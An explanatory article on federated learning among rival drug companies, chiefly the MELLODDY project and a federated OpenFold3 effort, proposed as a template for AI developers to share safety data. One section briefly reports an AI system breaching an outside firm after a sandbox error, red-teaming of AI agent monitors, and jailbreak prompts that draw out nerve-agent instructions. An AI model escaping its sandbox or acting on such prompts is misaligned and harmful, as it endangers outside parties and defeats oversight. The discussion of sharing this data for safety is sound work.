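# Federated learning among rival drug companies as a template for sharing AI safety data

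## What is federated learning, and why would competitors use it?

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party keeps its data and shares only changes to the model. Google introduced the method for mobile phones. Drug companies later adopted it because each holds decades of laboratory results that would improve everyone's predictions about new medicines, but none will show those results to a competitor. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a comparable problem sharing what they know about their models' failures.

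### Why drug companies want each other's data

Around 90% of the drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail, and bringing a new drug to market costs billions of euros, so companies try to weed out poor molecules early. A standard tool for this is a model that predicts from a molecule's structure whether it will act on a given protein or be toxic. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* points out that such a model is only trustworthy for substances that resemble those it was trained on. The range of chemistry in the training data therefore matters a great deal.

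No single company covers much of that range. A company tests the molecules its own projects call for, which are often closely related, and it runs any one laboratory test (an assay) on only a small fraction of its collection. Another company, working on other diseases, has different data. Public data are of limited help. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), the structural biologist Frank von Delft says there are "astonishingly little data" on how drugs interact with their protein targets.

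*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) explains why ten large drug companies would not take the obvious step of putting all their results in one database. Patents do not yet cover the vast majority of the results, so the companies treat them as trade secrets. A competitor who learned that a company was testing a particular compound might work out where the company's research was heading. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* (Simm, Humbeck and colleagues, 2021), the companies guard the structures of their molecules, the test results, the list of proteins they are targeting, the assays they run, and even the fact that one company's molecules look similar to another's.

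*Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* recounts how, in 2008, a group of drug-safety scientists realised that their companies together held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data in existence. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* says that a merged data set would be ideal for modellers, but rules it out because of confidentiality and intellectual property. Federated learning is meant to provide most of the benefit of a merged data set without creating one.

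### What the parties exchange

In this setting, a model is a mathematical function that takes in a description of a molecule and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the molecule blocks a certain protein. The function contains adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its predictions.

Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match known results. At each step, the computer measures the error in the current predictions, then calculates for each weight how quickly the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The computer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the whole step many thousands of times.

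In federated learning, the parties share model updates. An update is the change that training on one party's data makes to the model's weights, or the gradient used to compute that change. A drug company's update is a long list of numbers that doesn't explicitly include molecules or test results, but it can still reveal something about the records used to produce it.

### One round of federated averaging

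*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and proposed federated averaging, the algorithm that most later work starts from. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains its copy on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results into a new model.

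Suppose three firms have 100, 300 and 600 records, and the model has a single weight. All three firms start the round with that weight at 0.3. Each trains the model on its own records, and because the records differ, they end up with different weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server then averages these weights in proportion to the number of records each firm has.

| Firm | Records | Share of all records | Value after local training | Share × value |
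| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Joint model | 1,000 | 1.0 | | **0.44** |

A plain average of the three values would be about 0.37. The weighted one is higher because it counts every record equally, and firm C has most of the records. The firms could just as well send the changes they made, which are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. Averaged with the same shares, these come to +0.14, and adding that to the starting value gives 0.44 again. In general, if firm $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and reaches the value $w^k$, the new joint value is

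$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k$$

The server sends the value 0.44 to all three firms, and the next round begins. A real model has thousands or millions of weights, or more, and the server repeats the calculation for each one.

Every round of federated averaging begins with the server sending everyone the same model, because averaging separately trained models can fail if they start from different weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did significantly better on the full set of images than either model alone.

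The number of training steps between averages can vary. Phones have slow connections, so McMahan and colleagues let each phone take many steps before sending an update. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the standard method of averaging after every step, but taking more steps between averages can reduce accuracy somewhat. MELLODDY, the ten-company drug project that Oldenhof and colleagues describe, instead combined the companies' gradients after every step.

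### A few companies or millions of phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the "cross-device" setting, the participants are phones or similar devices, as many as ten billion of them. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and 5% or more of those drop out before finishing. A phone will probably help train a given model only once. In the "cross-silo" setting, the participants are organisations, such as drug companies, and there are typically between 2 and 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and they are almost always available and can take part in every round.

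Participants have different worries when they are a few companies rather than millions of phone owners. Ten companies can negotiate a contract with penalties, unlike a million phone owners. Phone owners mostly worry about Google and outsiders. Companies that train a model for their own use may never release it outside the group, so they worry less about outsiders and more about each other. Avent and colleagues note that organisations in this setting may be business competitors, and that a company may fear helping a rival that contributes little but gets the same model.

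The evidence on how organisations manage this in practice comes mostly from interviews. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who had worked on such projects in healthcare, finance and research. All of them described projects that ran under legal contracts, and in every working deployment one trusted central organisation handled both the paperwork and the averaging. One interviewee from a financial firm said that outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other. The sample is small, but the unanimity suggests that organisations still want someone they trust to run the project, even though federated learning reduces how much they must trust one another with their data.

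Kuo and colleagues also found that use of federated learning remains limited. Drug discovery is one of the more active areas. Amsen describes a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are testing the method on biologic drugs such as antibodies. Amsen also describes TuneLab, a platform through which Eli Lilly gives other companies access to its prediction models and in return trains those models on their data.

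### Other ways to compute on secrets

Oldenhof and colleagues place federated learning between two extremes. Pooling all the data on one server takes the least computation but protects secrecy the least. Cryptography can hide nearly everything but becomes too slow to be practical on large data sets. Developers of shared systems therefore often combine federated learning with one or more other technologies, which can also be used on their own when nobody needs to train a model.

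- **Secure aggregation** is a protocol that reveals the sum of the parties' updates but no single party's update.
- **Differential privacy** is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result, which the publisher enforces by adding random noise.
- **Secure multi-party computation** is cryptography that lets parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs hidden from one another; in an example from ICO (2023), the British data-protection regulator, three organisations learn their average spending by splitting each figure into random pieces and adding up the pieces.
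- **Private set intersection** is a protocol that shows two parties which items their lists share and nothing else about the lists.
- A **trusted execution environment** is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read.

The last of these has begun to change what federated learning means. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Google's Android keyboard in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments on Google's servers, instead of computing updates themselves. The decryption keys work only for programs that Google has listed in a public log. Google now defines federated learning by the control that participants keep over their data, whereas the earlier definition required the raw data to stay where it was. The drug companies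 in MELLODDY followed the earlier definition. They trained on their own data in their own part of the system and sent out only updates.

The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* calls these technologies critical tools but "not silver bullets". It says that combining them can help make up for the limits of each, but that it remains hard to balance usefulness, efficiency and ease of use.

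### The safety data that AI developers hold

AI developers also hold private records that could help their competitors avoid harm. These records fall into three kinds, each with its own commercial risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent public example of all three. A rival would most like to see the full internal records behind such publications.

An **incident report** describes something that went wrong with a model, in use or during a test. It covers what the model did, which safeguard failed, and what the developer changed afterwards. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR reported that a Meta AI system had breached an outside firm during security testing, after an error in the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain it. Other developers run similar tests and could check their own sandboxes for the same error. But they could also learn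 from a detailed report how good the model is at breaking into computers and how the developer's test systems work, and their sales staff might use the report to win customers from the developer.

**Evaluation results** are measurements of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a summary of its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had examined before release. By sharing such results early, developers could warn each other that a dangerous ability is arriving. But a rival could also learn from them, possibly from a single score, how strong an unreleased model is, where it is weak, and perhaps how soon it will go on sale.

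**Red-teaming data** are the records of deliberate attacks on a model or its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. METR red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and published an account in March 2026. A simpler example is a list of prompts that get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent after it has refused the direct question, along with the chatbot's answers. Another developer could use the list to block the same prompts, but could also infer how the first developer's safeguards work or train its own model on the recorded answers. If the list leaked, anybody could use the attacks, a danger with no close counterpart in a drug company's test results.

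The drug companies wanted to hide their data but were happy to share the model, which they trained for that purpose. An AI developer's most valuable secret is the weights of its main model, and in federated averaging every participant receives the joint weights. Rival developers will not average their main models together, so anything they train jointly would have to be a separate and probably much smaller model. They may not need to train anything to share incident reports and evaluation results, since they may only want to know whether others have seen the same failure.

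## How did ten drug companies train one model on data they kept secret?

The ten companies in MELLODDY split their model into two parts. They jointly trained the part that processes a molecule's structure, and each company privately trained the part that predicts the results of its own tests. A central server combined their updates to the joint part, but the companies disguised these updates so that whoever ran the server could not read them.

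MELLODDY stands for Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery. Mathieu Galtier of Owkin, an AI company in Paris, coordinated the project. He dates it from June 2019 to May 2022 in *We are Owkin* (2022). Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) lists the ten drug companies as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. Seven technical partners built and ran the platform, among them Owkin, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and universities in Leuven and Budapest. The group did one large training run a year, each on a new version of the platform.

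### Preparing the data separately

Nobody could look at all ten data sets at once to clean them up, so the companies had to agree beforehand on exactly how each would prepare its own. *Finding the right data preparation recipe*, a post on the MELLODDY project's blog, compares the resulting manual to a cookbook, because a more precise recipe makes it more likely that every company will produce data of the same quality. All the companies approved the manual, and the project's official outputs listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, include a new version for each yearly run.

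Each company prepared its data on its own premises. Its staff chose which assays to include, converted the units, labelled each assay by type and exported the results in a common file format. They then ran MELLODDY-Tuner, a shared program that the partners had built on open-source chemistry software and later published.

The program began by standardising the molecules. Chemists can write down the same molecule in several ways, such as with different charges or as different salts, and a model would treat each version as a different molecule. Simm and colleagues report that the program treats different salt forms of one parent compound as identical. It then turned each structure into a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros in which each position records whether the molecule contains certain small arrangements of atoms. Simm and colleagues used fingerprints with about 32,000 positions.

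The program also checked the test results for implausible values, combined repeated measurements and dropped any prediction task with too little data. It turned many results into yes-or-no questions. A typical assay measures how much of a substance it takes to produce an effect, so one question might be whether a molecule works below a certain concentration and another whether it works below ten times that concentration. Each company picked its own thresholds. Some 40,000 assays yielded more than 100,000 prediction tasks this way.

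Dividing the data into training and test sets was difficult because two companies might hold the same molecule, and they could not compare lists to find such overlaps. If one company trains on a molecule while another uses it as a test, the joint model gets credit for predicting something it has in effect already been trained on. Simm and colleagues describe a solution that uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Each company applies the function to the molecule's standardised structure, together with a secret that all ten share, and uses the resulting number to assign the molecule to a set. Identical molecules then land in the same set at every company.

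That still leaves molecules in the test set that closely resemble training molecules, which makes a model look better than it is. Simm and colleagues therefore compared several ways of keeping similar molecules together. Each company could run two of these alone. A third, which groups molecules by the distance between them, would have required comparisons across companies. Simm and colleagues expected the basic version of this method to be too slow for millions of molecules under secure multi-party computation.

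Before putting its data on the training platform, each company removed the chemical structures, the assay names and the protein targets. This left a table of fingerprints, a table of results, the assignment of molecules to training and test sets, and a list of task weights. Each assay appeared on the platform as just a column number, and only the company that owned the assay kept the file matching it to its column.

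Oldenhof and colleagues report that the main prediction tasks drew on about 100 million measurements, covering some 20 million molecules. With 40,000 assays, there were 800 billion possible pairs of molecule and assay, so the companies had measured about one in 8,000. They added roughly two billion cruder measurements from screens that test each molecule at a single concentration, and used these to train the models but not to score them. The project's main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), gives a higher total of more than 2.6 billion data points. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report to the EU, all ten companies used most of their accumulated discovery data.

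### A shared trunk and private heads

The companies kept their assays as separate prediction tasks instead of combining everyone's tests on a given protein into one. Simm and colleagues give two reasons for this. Two assays on the same protein generally give different numbers unless the laboratories set them up in nearly the same way. Matching the assays would also have required the companies to tell each other which proteins they were working on.

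The partners instead kept every assay as a separate task and split the neural network into a trunk and a head for each company. The trunk converts a molecule's fingerprint into a shorter list of numbers that describe the molecule in general terms. Each head uses that list to predict the results of one company's assays. All ten companies trained the trunk together, but each trained its own head and kept it private.

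In the simplest version, with one layer in the trunk, the calculation is

$$h = \sigma(W_0\, x), \qquad \hat{y}_p = W_p\, h$$

Here $x$ is the fingerprint, $W_0$ contains the trunk's weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $h$, is the list of intermediate numbers. $W_p$ contains the weights of company $p$'s head, and $\hat{y}_p$ is its list of predictions.

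Suppose the trunk turns a molecule into two numbers, 0.8 and 0.1. Company A's head has weights of 2 and −1 for one of its assays, which gives a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.5, so it predicts that the molecule is active. Company B's head has weights of −1 and 3 for a different assay, which gives a score of −1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = −0.5, so it predicts that the molecule is inactive. Both companies start from the same two numbers, but neither knows what the other predicts or for which protein.

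The companies could still gain from each other because the trunk's description has to work for every company's assays. A company that has tested few molecules from a chemical family gets a trunk shaped partly by other companies' data on that family. Simm and colleagues expected this to work even though nobody had matched the assays, as long as the companies' molecules and target proteins partly overlapped.

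The platform also allowed for a third component, a shared "catalogue" head for assays that aren't secret. Contract laboratories sell standard safety panels, which check a molecule against a set of proteins known to cause side effects, and many drug companies buy the same ones. Companies could agree to treat these tests as common tasks and jointly train a head for them. Only companies that contributed data to these tasks would receive the head. It could improve predictions further because the companies would share every weight in the model for these tasks.

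### What the companies minimised together

The error of the model on company $p$'s own data $D_p$ is called that company's loss, $\mathcal{L}_p$. The joint objective is a weighted sum of the ten losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{p=1}^{10} w_p\, \mathcal{L}_p(D_p, \theta_p)$$

$\theta_p$ stands for all the weights in company $p$'s model, both the trunk and the company's own head. The trunk's weights are the same in all ten models, and without this link each company would be training alone.

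The partners could choose the importance $w_p$ of each company. By default every data point counted equally, as in federated averaging. The partners also tried schemes that brought the companies' contributions closer to equal, but the default worked better for the joint model.

A sum is convenient because its gradient is the sum of the separate gradients. For the trunk, this gives

$$\nabla_{\text{trunk}} = \sum_{p=1}^{10} w_p\, \nabla_{\text{trunk}}\, \mathcal{L}_p$$

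Each company can compute its own term from its own data, and someone then has to add up the ten terms. A head appears in only one company's loss, so that company can compute the head's gradient and update it without communicating with anyone.

In each round, each company ran one batch of its molecules through the trunk and its own head, updated the head immediately, and sent the disguised, weighted trunk gradient to the server. The server returned the sum of the ten gradients, which every company applied to its copy of the trunk. The companies split their data into 50 or 80 batches and usually went through all of them about 20 times, so training a model took between 1,000 and 1,600 rounds.

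### Secure aggregation with numbers

A company's raw update could reveal which molecules it had trained on, so the companies disguised their updates with secure aggregation. Their version drew on earlier research into smart meters and on a protocol Google had designed for phones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) builds that protocol up from a simple scheme in which each pair of participants secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds up all the masked updates.

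Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have updates of 5, 2 and −1 for a single weight. A and B agree on a mask of 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 4. In each pair, the company that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Company | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Message to server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
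| A | 5 | +7 | −3 | | **9** |
| B | 2 | −7 | | +4 | **−1** |
| C | −1 | | +3 | −4 | **−2** |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **6** |

The server receives 9, −1 and −2 and adds them to get 6, the correct sum of the updates. Its operator cannot work out the individual updates from these messages because, for example, updates of 0, 0 and 6 with masks of 7, 2 and 6 would have produced the same three numbers.

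With ordinary numbers, a masked message can still reveal a little about the update, because an unusually large message is more likely to come from a large update. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by rounding the updates to whole numbers and using arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, then −1 becomes 99 and −2 becomes 98. The server adds 9, 99 and 98 to get 206, drops the hundreds and again gets 6. The companies draw each mask uniformly at random from the whole range, so every possible message is equally likely whatever the update was.

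A real update contains many numbers, and each needs its own mask. In the more efficient version of the Google protocol, two participants agree on one short secret, and each uses the same generator to expand it into an identical long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the secret through a standard cryptographic exchange, so even someone who relays all their messages cannot work it out.

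The scheme breaks if anyone drops out. If C's message never arrived, the server would add 9 and −1 and get 8 instead of 7, the sum of A's and B's updates, because the masks they share with C would not fully cancel. Phones often drop out, so Bonawitz and colleagues have each participant split its secrets into pieces and distribute them to the others. If a phone disappears, enough of the remaining ones can combine their pieces to reconstruct its masks. *DisAgg* (2026), a later paper on secure aggregation, points out that this takes much more work in large groups, because every participant shares a mask with every other. Ten companies form 45 pairs, while ten thousand phones would form about 50 million.

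MELLODDY's engineers turned this recovery feature off and required all ten companies to stay connected throughout, for secrecy as well as speed. If a company left halfway through, somebody could compare the totals before and after and attribute the difference to that company. The drawback was that a failure at one company could hold up the other nine.

### Hiding even the sum

In the Google protocol, the server's operator learns the sum of the updates. That suits Google, which wants the finished model, but the drug companies wanted to keep the model to themselves. Anyone who knew the trunk's starting weights and collected the sum from every round could reconstruct the trained trunk, and perhaps search it for traces of the companies' molecules.

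MELLODDY therefore added another mask that all ten companies had but the server did not. In the example with three companies, let this common mask be 20. The messages become 29, 19 and 18. The server adds them and sends back the total, 66, and each company subtracts 20 three times to recover the 6. The server's operator learns neither the separate updates nor their sum.

The companies learn the sum because they need it to update the trunk. Each company can then subtract its own update to see what the other nine contributed in total. If there were two companies, this would reveal the other's update exactly, but with ten, nine would have to work together to work out the tenth's update.

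### Why every company sent the same random entries

Masking and sending every number in every round was slow, and most of the numbers were zero. Most fingerprint positions are zero, and a trunk weight attached to a position has a non-zero gradient only if at least one molecule in the batch has a one there. It would have been much faster for each company to send only its non-zero entries.

However, the positions of the non-zero entries also reveal information. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has at least one weight for each word whose gradient is non-zero only when the user has typed that word, so the positions reveal which words the user has typed recently. For a drug company, they would show which arrangements of atoms occur in its molecules.

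The masks also cause a practical problem, because they cancel only when both companies in a pair send a value for the same entry. If A sends a masked value for the first entry and B sends nothing there, their shared mask stays in the total and makes it wrong. Secure aggregation hides each company's non-zero positions, so no company can know which entries the others need to send.

The companies solved this by sharing a secret seed, from which each company's software drew the same random subset of entries. Each company sent masked values for only those entries, even where the unmasked value was zero. The masks then cancelled in the total, and because the entries were chosen at random, the choice revealed nothing about anyone's molecules. The companies used the total to update the corresponding weights and left the rest unchanged for that round. This discarded some useful information each time,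 though Oldenhof and colleagues presumed that the loss of accuracy was minor.

*Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) proposes a more elaborate design. Each pair of participants uses a second shared secret to decide which entries they will both mask, so different participants can send different entries and the masks still cancel. With ten companies that were always online, a single list for everyone was simpler.

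### Separate cloud accounts

Each company prepared its data on site, cut the private networks in its Amazon cloud account off from the internet, and then uploaded the data to that account, which it alone owned. Only the masked trunk updates and some scores and records left the account. So when the partners said that data never left their owner, they meant that each company kept control of its data, even though the data were stored on Amazon's machines.

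The project also had two central accounts. Owkin managed the one containing the server that added up the updates. Kubermatic, a German software company, managed the other, which handled shared code, digital certificates and cost reports. The partners recorded which computations had run, and where, in a distributed ledger, a database that several parties maintain jointly. This is the "ledger" in the project's name. According to Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A*, an ordinary central database could have stored the same records, which contained nothing sensitive, but the companies would then have had to trust its operator not to alter them.

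Keeping the accounts separate made the system harder to run. Only a company's designated employee could access its account, so when something broke, the technical partners had to give advice without seeing the account themselves. *MELLODDY*, an article by Labelia, the foundation that managed operations, describes step-by-step guides that could include the exact line of code to type. Even so, a mistake at one company could create extra work for all the others, and the technicians had to schedule operations around ten companies' working hours.

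A simulator let a company test ideas on its own by dividing its data among several imaginary partners and running the whole procedure locally. The group used the results to decide what to include in the real run.

### Audits, votes and code review

Masks protect a company only if the software applies them, and a company's data are safe only if the program running in its account does not send them elsewhere. The companies had to trust the code, so they hired cirosec, an independent security firm, to examine the platform before each yearly run. Dieckmann and Göller's *IT security of the MELLODDY platform* describes the audits from the point of view of Bayer, which managed the auditor for the group. Cirosec had two weeks to review the design and code and try to break in. The developers then had two weeks to fix what it found, and cirosec spent another week testing the fixes. The drug companies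 had the final say on which problems needed fixing, since their data were at risk.

Each company then consulted its own security staff and voted on whether to take part. A run needed at least six votes out of ten. In the first two years, all ten voted in favour.

In both of those years, the developers discovered after the audit that parts of the platform did not work, and they had to change code that cirosec had already approved. There was no time for another full audit, so the partners required at least three drug companies to review any change for security problems before it went live. Dieckmann and Göller consider this acceptable as long as the changes are small and easy to understand. It is a sensible compromise, but even a small change can introduce a serious vulnerability, and three reviewers under deadline pressure are a weaker check than a professional audit. Cirosec reported its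 findings to the project team in confidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on the partners' own account of the platform's security. However, the partners who gave their approval also had the most to lose.

### What it cost to run

The computing for year three cost 1.189 million US dollars, or about 119,000 dollars per company if split evenly. This was a small sum compared with the project's budget of 18 million euros, as reported in Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). It covered 219 training plans, at an average of a little over 5,000 dollars each. There were so many plans because the partners experimented a lot, using four versions of the data set with different mixtures of yes-or-no and numerical tasks, and training in three phases.

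In the first phase, the companies trained on 60% of the data and used another 20% to choose settings such as the size of the network. In the second, they retrained with the best settings on that 80% and measured the results on the remaining 20%. In the third, they trained on all the data. This left none for testing the final models, but the companies assumed these models would be at least as good because they were trained on more data.

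One pass through the data took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, depending on the model and the number of batches, so 20 passes could take from a day and a half to nearly eleven days. Much of the difficulty came from transferring updates and from the memory that large models needed. Kubermatic reports that the second yearly run lasted three months and transferred 713,796 gigabytes, even though each company's data set stayed where it was.

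### What each company held at the end

Each company finished with a complete model, made up of the common trunk and its own private head. No company received another's head, so Bayer could not use its model to predict the results of Novartis's assays. Each company also kept the file that linked the numbered predictions to its real assays, without which the output would have meant little.

To use the model on a new molecule, a company's chemists computed the molecule's fingerprint with the same shared software and ran it through the trunk and head on their own systems, without needing to contact the other companies or the server again. Each company had also trained models on its own data alone, and it could use whichever model did best for each assay. Owkin's server had handled every update to the trunk, but only in masked form, so Owkin could not reconstruct the trunk from the updates.

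## How much did the drug companies gain?

All ten MELLODDY companies got better predictions from the joint model than from models trained only on their own data, but the typical gain was small. In 2026 a project with five companies produced a much larger gain, in a model that predicts how drugs fit into proteins. The two results are hard to compare because MELLODDY measured its gain against each company's own models, while the later project's headline figures are relative to a public model.

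### Ten companies against their own models

Each MELLODDY company compared its federated model with one it had trained alone. Oldenhof and colleagues explain that both used the same underlying software, so any improvement should come mainly from what the other nine companies contributed to the trunk. The test was also fairly strict because the companies split their data by chemical similarity. *Paper comment*, a review of the results by a chemist who once worked under the project's leader, Hugo Ceulemans, notes that this gives lower scores than a random split but is closer to a real drug project.

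It is awkward to average scores over 40,000 assays, because some are much easier to predict than others. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, has improved modestly, but one that goes from 0.94 to 0.99 has lost most of its remaining error. The partners therefore calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the joint model had closed. They called this the relative improvement of proximity to perfection:

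$$\text{improvement} = \frac{s_{\text{joint}} - s_{\text{alone}}}{1 - s_{\text{alone}}}$$

If a company's own model scores 0.70, the gap to a perfect score of 1 is 0.30. A 4% improvement closes 4% of that gap, which is 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012, so the joint model scores 0.712.

A typical company gained roughly that much. *Paper comment* reports gains of over 4% for yes-or-no predictions and over 2% for numerical ones, with highs of 12.5% and 4.8%. Even the 12.5% gain would raise a score of 0.70 only to about 0.74. The project's main paper, *MELLODDY*, says each company improved on its "classification and/or regression models", so some may have improved only one type.

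Gains were markedly larger for pharmacokinetic tests, which measure how the body absorbs, distributes and gets rid of a drug, and for the standard safety panels. A likely reason is that these tests differ less between companies. Each company picks its own proteins to target, but all of them need to know how long a drug stays in the blood and whether it is likely to cause side effects. If that is right, competitors in other industries may also gain most from sharing data about hazards they all face.

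More data kept improving the predictions, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Adding the cruder measurements from single-concentration screens still helped. The paper describes the return as "saturating", which suggests that an eleventh company with similar data would have added less than the earlier ones did.

### Predictions a chemist can use

The partners also checked whether the joint model could make confident predictions about more molecules. They used conformal prediction, a method based on a model's errors on known examples, to determine which molecules could be labeled "active" or "inactive" at a chosen level of confidence. The share of molecules with a clear label rose by a median of 5.5%, and by as much as 9.7%.

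*Paper comment* argues that the 5.5% gain is more useful than it sounds. In a collection of one million molecules, it means 55,000 more molecules that a team can act on with 95% accuracy. Most of the additional predictions are "inactive", so the joint model mainly helps chemists decide which molecules not to make. That is still useful, since most molecules are inactive against any given protein and each test costs money.

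The 95% figure, however, holds only if new molecules resemble those used to calibrate the method, and *Paper comment* doubts that they do when the data come from ten companies with different chemistry. The review also calls the samples on which the partners measured confidence very small, and asks why they did not try the models on a commercial catalogue of hundreds of millions of molecules.

It also criticizes the choice of scores. When chemists screen a large collection, they test only the molecules at the top of the model's ranking, so they want to know how many more active ones they'll find there than by picking at random. This is called enrichment, and the partners did not report it. A small rise in the average score could mean many more hits at the top of the list or hardly any more. The averages also hide differences between assays. The gain in confident predictions reached about 20%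 for some tasks, while noisy assays that no model can predict well pull the average down.

Even a small gain could pay for itself, because MELLODDY's total budget was tiny compared with the cost of developing one drug. But the published results only measure predictions, and turning a slightly better prediction into a drug that works takes much more work.

### A scarcer kind of data

Most modern drugs work by attaching to a protein. A co-folding model takes a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, and predicts the three-dimensional shape they form together. Chemists can then see which parts of the molecule touch the protein and what they might change. The best-known co-folding model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. OpenFold3 is an open counterpart from Mohammed AlQuraishi's lab at Columbia University.

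These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 experimentally determined structures. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or investigational drug. Apheris, a German company, provides the federated learning software for the AISB Network, a group of nine drug companies, so it has an interest in making public data look inadequate. But there is independent evidence that the models struggle with unfamiliar structures. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article from the Chinese portal NetEase, describes tests in which a University of Basel team altered proteins and ligands in ways that should have changed how they fit together. The models' predictions barely changed, which suggests that the models had largely memorised their training data.

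The drug companies have many more such structures in their own archives, possibly more than the whole public archive holds. *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (Reuters, October 2025) reported that Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex were joining AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson to train OpenFold3 on some of these structures, in a project called the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative. Each company contributed several thousand structures, for a total of 20,167.

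### A month on 80 processors

The five companies started with a version of OpenFold3 already trained on public data and fine-tuned it on their own structures, whereas MELLODDY had started from nothing. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each company used 16 NVIDIA H100 processors in its own cloud environment, 80 in total, for close to a month. That is up to about 58,000 processor-hours. If an hour on an H100 costs four dollars, the computing cost about 230,000 dollars, not counting the staff who prepared the data and kept the system running.

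The companies in MELLODDY combined their updates after every batch of data. OpenFold3 was too large for that because each update was about two gigabytes and the network connections were slow. Each company training OpenFold3 instead adjusted its own copy of the model ten times between merges, using eight batches for each adjustment. This is closer to the original federated averaging method.

Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* describes earlier tests, run on NVIDIA's cloud, of how much federated training might reduce accuracy. With the right settings, federated training of OpenFold3 and a similar model could match training on one combined data set. So the five companies probably lost little accuracy by keeping their structures apart.

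The companies had to wait for one another because the server could not merge the updates until the last one arrived. If one company took 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round, 500 rounds would take over three hours longer. Apheris chose this arrangement mainly so that every company would contribute equally and faster ones would not bias the model towards their own data. A company could join a training cycle only once its processors, software and security approvals were ready.

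Preparing the data was harder still. The companies stored their structures in different formats with different naming rules, and nobody could inspect all five collections. As in MELLODDY, the companies agreed on a common standard, and each checked its own data against it. When one company solved a problem with an unusual file, the others could often use the same fix. The work took less than ten weeks from the first federated training run to the finished model.

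### Results on 1,056 unseen structures

The companies held back 1,056 private structures for testing. They chose these from projects unlikely to appear in another company's training data, which reduced the risk that the model had already been trained on very similar structures.

They scored the predictions in two ways. An interface prediction counted as good if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how closely the distances between atoms where the ligand meets the protein matched the experiment. A ligand's pose, meaning its position and orientation in the protein, counted as correct if its atoms were within about 2 ångströms of their true places, which is slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

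Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the figures before and after fine-tuning. The average for public models comes from Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*, and the scores for Boltz-2, the strongest public model tested, come from 网易.

| Model | Used the companies' private structures | Good interfaces | Correct poses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | No | 35.6% | 28.9% |
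| Average public model | No | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2 | No | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| Jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3 | Yes | **52.1%** | **46.8%** |

Out of 1,056 structures, the joint model got about 174 more interfaces and 189 more poses right than the model it started from. It also improved at predicting interfaces between proteins, which the team had not trained it to do. On 443 structures made up of several proteins, it predicted 62.6% of these interfaces well, compared with around 40% for the public model used as a reference.

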